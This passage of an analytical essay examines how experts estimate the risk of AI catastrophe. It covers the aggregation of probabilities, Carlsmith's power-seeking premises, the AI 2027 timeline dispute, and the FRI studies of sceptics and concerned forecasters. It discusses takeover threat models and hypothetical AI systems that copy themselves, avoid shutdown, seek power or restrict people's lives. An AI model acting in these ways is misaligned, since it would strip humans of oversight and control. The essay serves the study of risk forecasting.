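Asking about frequencies should help somewhat. Tversky and Koehler found less subadditivity when people estimated how often something happens than when they estimated its probability. An organiser could ask experts to imagine 100 futures and say how many end in catastrophe by each route. But the mechanics were already estimating frequencies, and they still did not notice the missing branches.

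Either the general or the detailed description may give the better answer. Someone who forgot about flat batteries will make a better estimate after seeing them listed, but a diagram that divides them into two kinds may lead someone who had already thought of them to give them too much weight. Subadditivity alone shows that the answers are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong. For cars, a researcher could check the answers against repair records.

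For AI catastrophe, the available evidence only concerns whether people's estimates are consistent with each other. A health economist who posts as Froolow surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, three websites where people discuss AI risk. The questions closely followed Carlsmith's premises. Respondents estimated the probability of each step and of the catastrophe as a whole, and on average the product of the steps was close to the overall estimate. So splitting the problem into steps does not seem to have lowered their estimates much. But many of them probably knew how the model worked, and they could have adjusted one answer to fit the others. The questions were also not entirely clear, and Froolow noticed from the responses that people understood "alignment" differently.

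### Averaging before or after multiplying

Even if every expert gives exactly the numbers she believes, the organisers can lose the disagreement when they combine them. Suppose one expert gives 90% at each of six steps and another gives 30%. The first expert's total is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, and the second's is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. The average of the two totals is

(53.1% + 0.07%) / 2 = 26.6%.

The organisers could instead average the answers at each step, which gives 60% every time, and then multiply. The result is

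0.6⁶ = 4.7%.

Both calculations use the same expert opinions. Averaging them step by step creates an imaginary expert who is moderately worried about every step, and multiplying several moderate probabilities gives a small number.

Which calculation is right depends on what one step reveals about the next. Suppose the organisers trust both experts equally at first, and the first step then happens. The first expert had given it three times the probability that the second had, so she now deserves three times the weight, or 75% against 25%. The average for the second step should therefore be

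(75% × 90%) + (25% × 30%) = 75%.

Each further step that happens shifts more weight to the first expert. The correct averages for the six steps are 60%, 75%, 84%, 87.9%, 89.3% and 89.8%, and multiplying them gives 26.6% again. The same reasoning applied to Trump's six stages, where each victory made it more likely that he was a strong campaigner. The lower figure of 4.7% is right only if the organisers can learn nothing from who was right about one step about who is right about the others. That seems unlikely when one expert is more worried at every step.

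Two of Carlsmith's reviewers, Soares and Thorstad, gave probabilities that multiply to 69% and 0.00002% respectively. The average of those totals is about 35%. Averaging their answers premise by premise instead gives 80%, 60%, 45%, 62.5%, 47.75% and 99%, which multiply to 6.4%, close to Carlsmith's own 5.1%. A reader who saw only the 6.4% might think the reviewers had broadly confirmed his estimate, even though Soares's total was more than three million times Thorstad's.

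The average of the totals also hides the split, since neither reviewer thinks the risk is anywhere near 35%. Organisers who want to show the disagreement need to publish each expert's full set of answers, because a reader cannot tell from the averages for each premise whether the same people were worried at every step.

### Drawing each step from a different person

Froolow used the survey to argue that the risk is probably much lower than people in the field believe. The analysis was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, for arguments that could change its views about AI. Froolow first searched the two main forums for models that laid out the steps to catastrophe and gave a probability for each, and found eleven sets of numbers. One was Carlsmith's and the other ten came from reviews of his report, so all eleven used essentially the same structure.

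The contest asked about catastrophe from an out-of-control AI once such technology exists. Froolow therefore dropped Carlsmith's premise about timing and his 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude cases in which somebody deliberately tells the AI to wipe out humanity. Froolow combined the answers using a method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers to get a single "synthetic" estimate. It did this 5,000 times, and each estimate usually combined answers from several people.

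About half of the synthetic estimates were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Their ordinary average was about 9.6%. Froolow's headline figure of 1.6% was their *geometric mean of odds*. To calculate it, one converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability. Froolow concluded that the risk is probably below 3%.

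The estimates bunch at the low end because a high answer cannot make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give a running product of 1.3%, and even a last answer of 100% cannot raise it. To check that disagreement between respondents was causing the effect, Froolow ran the simulation on Carlsmith's own probabilities with only tiny random changes. The results stayed close to Carlsmith's original total.

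But the simulation treats the answers to different steps as independent. In the example with two experts, one at 90% and the other at 30%, it would produce 64 equally likely combinations. Only one consists entirely of the first expert's answers. In 42 of the 64, at least three answers come from the second expert, which puts the product below 2%. The simulation would therefore give about a two-thirds chance of living in a low-risk world, although the experts are evenly split between a low risk and a very high one. The average of the 64 products is 4.7%, the same figure that comes from averaging each step first.

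Readers raised this objection soon after Froolow posted the essay. At one reader's suggestion, Froolow compared the synthetic estimates with the products of each respondent's own answers. If the answers were independent, it would make little difference whether the six numbers came from six people or one.

| | Answers mixed across respondents | Each respondent's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 9.6% | 17.3% |
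| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Mixing the answers reduced the ordinary average by nearly half. A few missing responses may account for some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from people who were worried, or unworried, about several steps at once. Froolow thought the change was tolerable because the uncertainty covered orders of magnitude. This is a fair defence of the claim that the estimates are very uneven, since the second column is uneven too, but a weaker defence of the 1.6%, because the contest's organisers had said that an estimate below 3% would make them change direction.

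The choice of row in the table matters more than the choice of column. Another reader, who worked at the foundation behind the contest but had no role in judging it, argued that anyone deciding what to bet on should use the ordinary average. Suppose you win a bet if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, but the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you don't know which. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and if both are equally likely, it is 25% overall. The geometric mean of odds gives only 9%. If the bet pays $80 when you win and costs $20 when you lose, taking it gains you $5 on average, but someone who used the 9% would turn it down.

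Froolow replied that both averages were only summaries and that funders should look at the whole distribution, perhaps preparing one strategy for a low-risk world and another for a high-risk one. But the distribution describes the spread of opinion among 42 people, after the simulation has mixed their opinions. Froolow's suggestion would be good advice if the distribution described how dangerous AI might turn out to be. Froolow acknowledged that the results depend on treating a survey about AI risk as if it measured the risk itself.

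A third objection concerned the structure. A reader pointed out that if the survey had asked about a list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive, the same method would have produced many synthetic estimates with a very low chance of survival, which the reader thought would be just as misleading. Froolow agreed that the structure needed separate study and had tried only a small variation, merging some steps to leave four. Very low estimates became less common, but the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. This test could not answer the objection, because catastrophe still required every step to happen.

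### A curve that decides the date

A model's structure also includes the shape of any curve the modeller extends into the future. A dispute over *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid AI progress, shows how much can depend on that shape. The model behind the scenario's timeline forecasts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The model doesn't cover catastrophe itself, but the date matters for models that do because it affects how much time people have to make such systems safe.

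The simpler version of the timeline model starts from METR's measurements of *time horizons*. An AI system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person one hour. The forecasters estimated the current time horizon, how quickly it was doubling, and how long a superhuman coder's would have to be. They gave about 45% weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

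In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), a computational physicist worked out what this curve implies. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one is shorter by a fraction α (alpha), the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

T + T(1 − α) + T(1 − α)² + … = T / α.

The forecasters' central value for T was 4.5 months, and α was 10%, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The formula includes neither the starting time horizon nor the length required for a superhuman coder. A curve that started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would still reach infinity after 45 months. It would take about 44 months to reach 15 minutes, then pass every longer time horizon in the last month. On an ordinary exponential curve with the same doubling time, starting at 15 nanoseconds would delay the forecast by more than 13 years.

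Uncertainty about the doubling time makes some difference, but the curve limits how much. The forecasters' 80% range for T ran from 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the infinite time horizon between 25 and 90 months away. The full model shortened these times by assuming that AI would speed up research. The original version put no uncertainty on α, although halving it to 5% would double these times.

titotal then drew six curves that could each be said to fit METR's data, if one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring certain points. The model's two main forecasters disagreed about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need. One thought a month and a half and the other, Eli Lifland, thought ten years. The table gives the date at which each curve reaches each of these.

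| Shape of the curve | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time, and AI speeds up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast exponential growth of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| The long-run exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | never | never |

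The two forecasters' required time horizons differ by a factor of about 80. This puts their dates four years apart on the long-run exponential trend, but only about six months apart on the *AI 2027* curve. If organisers built that curve into a form and asked experts only for the required time horizon, the experts would seem to agree closely about the date, whatever they thought about the difficulty of the job.

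The model's more elaborate version began with the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The forecasters had fitted a curve to past scores and presented a range of dates from it, but titotal found that the simulation ignored the fit and used dates they had entered directly. Lifland said that the fit had informed those dates. The fit assumed that AI scores would level off at 2.0, well above the best human score of about 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached the human score.

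In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data and said they had spent little time comparing alternatives before publishing. They thanked titotal for pointing out a bug in how the model handled AI's effect on the speed of research. Fixing it delayed the median date by nine months. After all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the forecasters' own, Lifland's median in the simpler version moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

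But they defended the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more weight. Their main argument was that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition. If such a system is possible with finite computing power and research, the trend must at some point rise faster than an exponential. They also argued that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so a system that can manage a one-year project may need little extra skill for a two-year one.

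The first argument is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show when or how sharply. Lifland tested the 10% figure against his own sense of how much harder longer tasks are. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks suggested that each doubling should be about 7% easier than the last, while comparing weeks with years suggested 30%. No single value of α fits both, so the curve's shape did not match his intuitions, but he kept it because he found no better curve that was equally simple.

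In response to the 15-nanosecond test, the forecasters said that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This would shift the whole curve later. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the parameters can't be set independently. An expert who changed only the starting value on a form would get a forecast that the model's builders consider wrong.

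*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of titotal's work but argued that it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. With so few measurements, even a close match would not have settled much. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to the same points, and they were nearly indistinguishable up to 2025. But one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a time horizon of a few months. Choosing between them takes an argument about how AI progress works, which is what the two sides really disagree about.

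AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a new model, released in December 2025, that moved the group's median date for the full automation of coding three to five years later. Most of the change came from how the model represented AI's contribution to research, and the forecasters said these modelling changes had affected their views more than the new evidence had. Users can now replace the superexponential curve with an exponential one, or with one on which doublings get harder. Lifland set his personal median at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and limitations. This allowance is a residual branch for a forecast of timing, and he had to set its size by judgement.

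The group's forecasts have since become shorter again. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than automated coding, would probably arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown. The original date may therefore prove nearly right. That would not show that the original curve was right, because several other curves in the table also allow for rapid progress, and the code that produced the date contained a bug.

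Models with different structures can also give similar dates. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reduced the new model's 33 parameters to eight. He had found that the parameter for whether doublings get easier could by itself move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. His version directly estimates the share of AI research that AI can do, without using time horizons. It also assumes that AI never automates all of the work and that the tasks left to people slow the rest. Its median date for 99% automation was 2032, and Kwa concluded that the larger model's results were fairly robust to simplification.

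Kwa got an early date without the superexponential curve, which is some reassurance that the early date doesn't depend on it. The agreement is less informative about assumptions the two models share. Kwa took his parameter values partly from other timeline models, and he treated the growth of computing power as given. He also drew most of the parameters independently, as Froolow had done with the steps to catastrophe. In his simulations, a date after 2036 generally required automation to come slowly and software improvements to become much harder to find. If one underlying difficulty would cause both, late dates are more likely than they are under independent draws.

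## What studies of AI experts show about their disagreement

A study can detect structural disagreement only if it lets experts express it, and a single probability of catastrophe doesn't. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) starts from published totals, which run from 0% for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. It then gives illustrative values for four component probabilities that are consistent with such totals, but many other values would fit equally well. In a model that multiplies four probabilities, a total of 50% could come from 84% for each, or from 50% for one and 100% for the rest. Even if an expert thought all four components were the wrong ones, a modeler could still find values that matched her total.

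Researchers can learn more about expert disagreement by asking about each step separately, especially if experts may also comment, skip a step, or give a total that differs from the product of their step probabilities. Carlsmith's reviewers did all three.

### Twelve reviews of one argument

The table shows the probabilities in Carlsmith's index of the reviews, plus Soares's six off-the-cuff figures. Columns 1 to 6 give the probabilities for the six premises, from the feasibility of APS systems to existential catastrophe, and the product is calculated from them.

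| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
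| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | – | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | none | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | under 0.001% |
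| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Two reviewers each left one premise blank. Wallace gave no probability that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist, gave none for the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems.

Kokotajlo's total is 21 points higher than the product of his probabilities for the premises. If he meant both figures literally, he thought there was a 38% chance of catastrophe given that at least one premise failed. But he also worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and thought he should defer somewhat to people more pessimistic than himself, so he may have distrusted his answers to the steps without having a particular missing route to catastrophe in mind. Lifland's extra risk is easier to interpret. He put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI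 in any way at about 35–40%, which includes 5 to 10 points from routes outside the chain of premises. Carlsmith's figure for those routes was one or two points.

Experts can reach similar totals for very different reasons. Wallace and Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team, both ended up at 2%. Wallace doubted that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. Anonymous 1 thought they very probably would be, but expected warnings and corrections to prevent a trillion-dollar failure. If feasibility by 2070 is now close to certain and nothing else changes, the product of Wallace's answers rises from 1.7% to 17%, while the product of Anonymous 1's answers rises only from 2.3% to 2.5%.

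Most of the structural objections are in the written comments. Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, and to the possibility that people will voluntarily hand power to AI systems. The table does not record the point about voluntary transfer. Nanda thought warning shots should have their own variable. Anonymous 2 objected that the framing neglects correlations between catastrophes from misaligned AI and those from human misuse. Wallace suspected that nobody will know how to build APS systems without also understanding their goals, which would link the first premise to the third. By a rough count, seven of the twelve reviewers asked for a different set of events, links or combining rule.

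### Superforecasters answer the same questions

In September 2022 the forecasting company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's premises to 21 *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Ten of them were also AI experts. They worked alone at first. The company then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge one another and other superforecasters could join in. It collected final answers in May 2023.

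| Premise | Carlsmith | Median, 2022 | Range, 2022 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 5–91.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 20–100% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 5–100% | 58% |
| 4. Power-seeking does $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 0.001–100% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 0–70% | 5% |
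| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 0.1–100% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | – | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | see below | 1% |

The superforecasters were less worried than Carlsmith because they gave a lower combined probability to the last three premises. Their 2022 medians for those premises multiply to about 3%, compared with 25% for him. Their medians for the first three multiply to 29%, compared with his 21%, so their lower concern did not come from expecting AI to be weak or easy to align.

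The answers to the sixth premise, that humanity's permanent loss of power would destroy its long-term potential, fall into two clusters. Nine people gave 95% or more, eight gave 20% or less, and only four were in between. The median of 76.5% falls between the clusters, so it doesn't represent either group. Answers to this premise depend more on values and definitions than on forecasting. Those who gave low answers may have thought that people could live well under AI rule, taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, or forgotten to assume the earlier premises. In the first two cases, the disagreement is about the outcome itself.

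Most of the superforecasters gave totals that roughly matched the product of their steps, but a few did not. One AI expert gave a total of 15% with steps that multiply to 0.4%. Another gave 5% with steps that multiply to 0.007%, and a forecaster without AI expertise wrote "20% or around 0%". These people may have had other routes to catastrophe in mind. But another forecaster gave a total of 12% with steps that multiply to 16%, and additional routes can't explain a total below the product. At least some of the mismatches must be mistakes or misunderstandings, so a high total is only weak evidence that the forecaster rejects the structure.

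Between the two rounds, the product of the medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median total rose from 0.3% to 1%. These changes don't necessarily conflict, because the group had changed and the medians for different steps can come from different people. But anyone who recorded only the estimates for each step would have concluded that discussion had made the group less worried, when its median estimate of the total risk had more than tripled.

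Definitions mattered as well. In 2023 the superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 but only a 40% chance that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would exist by then. If AGI did exist by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause humanity's extinction or drastically curtail its future by 2200. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, more than twice their total on Carlsmith's form. The later deadline, the less detailed description of how the catastrophe happens, or both may explain the difference.

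### Eight weeks of argument

Experts and superforecasters debated AI in a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

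FRI then tried a smaller and more intensive format called an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Participants wrote out their reasoning on a forum and had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group every two weeks.

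| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who know AI well |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median risk by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |

The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap can't be generalised to AI experts as a whole. How little the gap closed is informative, though. Simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain it, because the groups could summarise each other's best arguments well. Scientists who collaborate with opponents on ordinary research questions do not always change their minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported a shift in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% gave more complicated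 answers.

Several of the changes had little to do with the other side's arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the response of governments and the public to AI. One, who went from 21% to 18%, said of regulation, "I did not really include this as part of my original model". Adding this node was a structural revision, but it lowered the total by only three points. Another concerned participant shifted some probability from catastrophe to AI "takeover". FRI counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a takeover that left people alive but powerless did not count, and this participant's estimate could fall even if they were just as worried as before.

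### Putting a number on a crux

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. FRI turned the most promising ones into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the risk of catastrophe if the event did not happen and ranked the questions by their *value of information* (VOI), which measures how much a person should expect to learn from the answer.

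Write U for the catastrophe and c for the crux event. The size of a move from probability *p* to probability *q* is

K(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

and the value of information is the average size of the move, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(c) × K(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × K(P(U | not c), P(U)).

In FRI's example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her risk estimate rises to 28%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10,

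VOI = (0.35 × 0.0080) + (0.65 × 0.0027) = 0.0045.

Alice would learn whether the catastrophe happens from the answer to the most informative question possible, which would be worth 0.217. Her crux is worth about 2% of that, which was typical of the better questions for the concerned group.

A person who is nearly certain cannot expect to change her estimate much. If she puts the risk at 0.1%, she can give at most a 10% chance to learning something that would raise it to 1%, because otherwise her present estimate would have to be higher. The sceptics expect small updates partly because they start from low estimates.

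The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find by the end of 2030 that AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI gives the example of a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. Their gap of 22.7 points would widen to about 30 if the evaluators found these abilities and narrow to about 19 if they did not. Both thought the second result more likely, so they should expect the answer to reduce their disagreement by about 5%.

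The groups' other top cruxes had nothing in common, apart from whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's were about alignment research and a war between major powers, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power. If most members of a chosen panel of alignment researchers halved their own risk estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates.

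On one question, participants disagreed about the direction of the effect. FRI asked what it would mean if world economic output grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten participants thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely and four saw no difference. The concerned group split six to five, with the majority expecting lower risk. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, others as a sign that dangerous AI was close. This disagreement may be structural, but it could also be parametric, since two people could agree that growth is evidence of both control and danger and disagree only about which link is stronger.

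The design makes such possibilities hard to separate. Most participants seem to have treated each event as evidence about the world in 2030, not as a cause of higher or lower risk. Someone who became more worried on hearing of new AI regulation, for example, might have thought that governments had acted because AI had become dangerous. FRI also asked about one event at a time, so experts who disagree about how events combine could give identical answers. Suppose that events A and B are independent and each has a 50% chance. One expert puts the risk at 0% if neither happens, 10% if one does and 20% if both do. Another puts it at 5% unless both happen, and at 25% if they do. Both experts would give a total risk of 10%, and both would say that A alone would move it to 15% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. They would also give the same answers for B.

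The conditional estimates were also unstable. Concerned participants considered a scenario in which AI causes two escalating disasters by 2030. Their median estimate of the risk if it happened was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the scenario, and 17% when they spent about an hour.

### A thousand years instead of eighty

The gap narrowed a great deal when FRI changed the deadline and asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a severe fall in people's wellbeing. The medians were as follows.

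| When one of these outcomes first happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in this period | 70% | 60% |

The rows do not add up to exactly 100% because each is a separate median. Over the whole thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a bad outcome at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI will surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

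Timing therefore accounts for much of the gap, though not all of it, and would be a parameter in a model with dates. The concerned group's median probability that an AI system would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. For a large fall in wellbeing by 2100 because people misuse AI, the sceptics' median was 4%, twice that of the concerned group. The two groups' similar thousand-year totals may therefore consist of different disasters, and a policymaker trying to prevent them would need to know which ones each group had in mind.

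When FRI asked sceptics what they expected instead of catastrophe, some said AI would remain a tool like the internet, or that people and AI would gradually merge. Others thought powerful AI might be developed but not widely deployed. The median sceptic gave this outcome a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. None of Carlsmith's premises covers this possibility separately, although it would lower the probability of several of them.

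### Letting experts choose the questions

In another FRI project, experts chose the intermediate events. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would reduce the world's population to below 5,000 people before 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate. These events form a *conditional tree*, a diagram that branches according to whether each event happens. The 10% chance could be conditional on an earlier event in the tree, so an interviewee could name something that might happen by 2030 and then say what would matter by 2050 if it did.

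The researchers turned the interviewees' suggestions into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters rated them by value of information. The researchers also compared 13 interview questions with ten popular questions about AI from two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites.

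One of the highest-rated questions had no counterpart in Carlsmith's chain. The question was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would seriously restrict people's lives through administrative decisions, for instance by stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. This is closer to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe than to a sudden takeover. The superforecasters ranked it second of the 23 questions in the comparison, and the experts also found it informative. A survey limited to Carlsmith's six premises would not have shown that this question mattered to them.

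The method still fixes extinction as the outcome at the end of the tree. An expert who fears that people will survive without any power can include that outcome only as a warning sign of extinction, and she can't include it at all if she doesn't think it leads there. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that everyone in the study was either a concerned expert or a relatively sceptical superforecaster, so any difference in the questions the two groups prefer could come from their views on risk, their forecasting skill or their professional training. The method took a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews and 75 questions to write.

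### Does being right about the near term help?

A much better record on recent AI progress might be a reason to trust one group's long-term view over the other's. But experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about short-term developments, and those shared forecasts cannot show which group is more accurate. Both could also be wrong where they differed. Experts expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had underestimated AI progress.

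In a similar example from the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic in 2023 gave a 20% chance that AI would be solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave 10%. AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades, so the sceptics were closer, but neither group had thought this would matter much. The concerned group's median probability of AI catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such problems by 2030 and about 24% if it didn't, and the sceptics' median was about 0.1% either way.

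Fast progress weakens the sceptics' argument that complex changes take a long time. It has less bearing on their other main arguments, that killing everyone is very difficult and that AI systems may have no reason to try. A sceptic who relied mostly on those could be wrong in every forecast about AI capabilities and keep nearly the same estimate of extinction risk.

### Do sceptics simply know less about AI safety?

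Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), suggests that differences in familiarity with AI safety help explain the disagreement. Field found that many highly skilled machine learning experts have had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas are also the least worried about catastrophe. The experts divide into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

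This correlation may arise because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to read them. FRI's study partly tests the first explanation, because its sceptics read material recommended by people worried about AI and questioned experts from organisations such as DeepMind. After a median of 80 hours, their median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. But most of them were superforecasters who had already shown scepticism, so the machine learning researchers in Field's survey might react differently to arguments they had never seen.

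Whether Field's two camps disagree structurally depends on what their members mean. Someone who thinks AI will remain a tool may keep Carlsmith's premise about power-seeking in the model and give it a very low probability. Or she may think the danger from a tool comes from whoever uses it, and so need a model that includes human users. We can't tell which view she holds from her camp and her total probability of catastrophe alone.

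### Different models, or different starting points?

FRI's study, whose participants had weeks to discuss their disagreement, provides some direct evidence that sceptics and concerned participants combine events differently. One concerned participant, under the pseudonym Teshi, described the sceptics' reasoning as "default-success", meaning that they list what must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities. Teshi described the concerned group's reasoning as "default-failure", meaning that they list what must go right for humanity to survive. Three sceptics named the long chain of events needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the concerned group. Soares and Carlsmith have the same dispute.

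Their answers about alignment also suggest different models. Both groups gave a 5% chance that researchers would find a convincing theoretical solution to alignment by 2030. If researchers did, the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%. In Carlsmith's model, a solution should greatly reduce the risk whatever the starting number. The sceptics may therefore have had a model in which misalignment matters less. But a panel chosen by the concerned group would judge whether the solution was convincing, and the sceptics may not have trusted the panel. They may also have seen no point in adjusting such a small number in a ten-minute forecast.

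Other results suggest that the groups largely share a model but start from different assumptions about what usually happens. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society will respond. All four could be nodes in one model, and each group understood why the other thought they mattered. They disagreed about how to choose the numbers. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they wanted real demonstrations of danger. The concerned group started from cases in which the arrival of a more intelligent species drove others extinct, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments.

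The second explanation seems too simple for the reviews of Carlsmith's report, in which reviewers asked for missing routes and links. It fits FRI's two groups fairly well, but FRI studied only 22 people and chose them because they disagreed.

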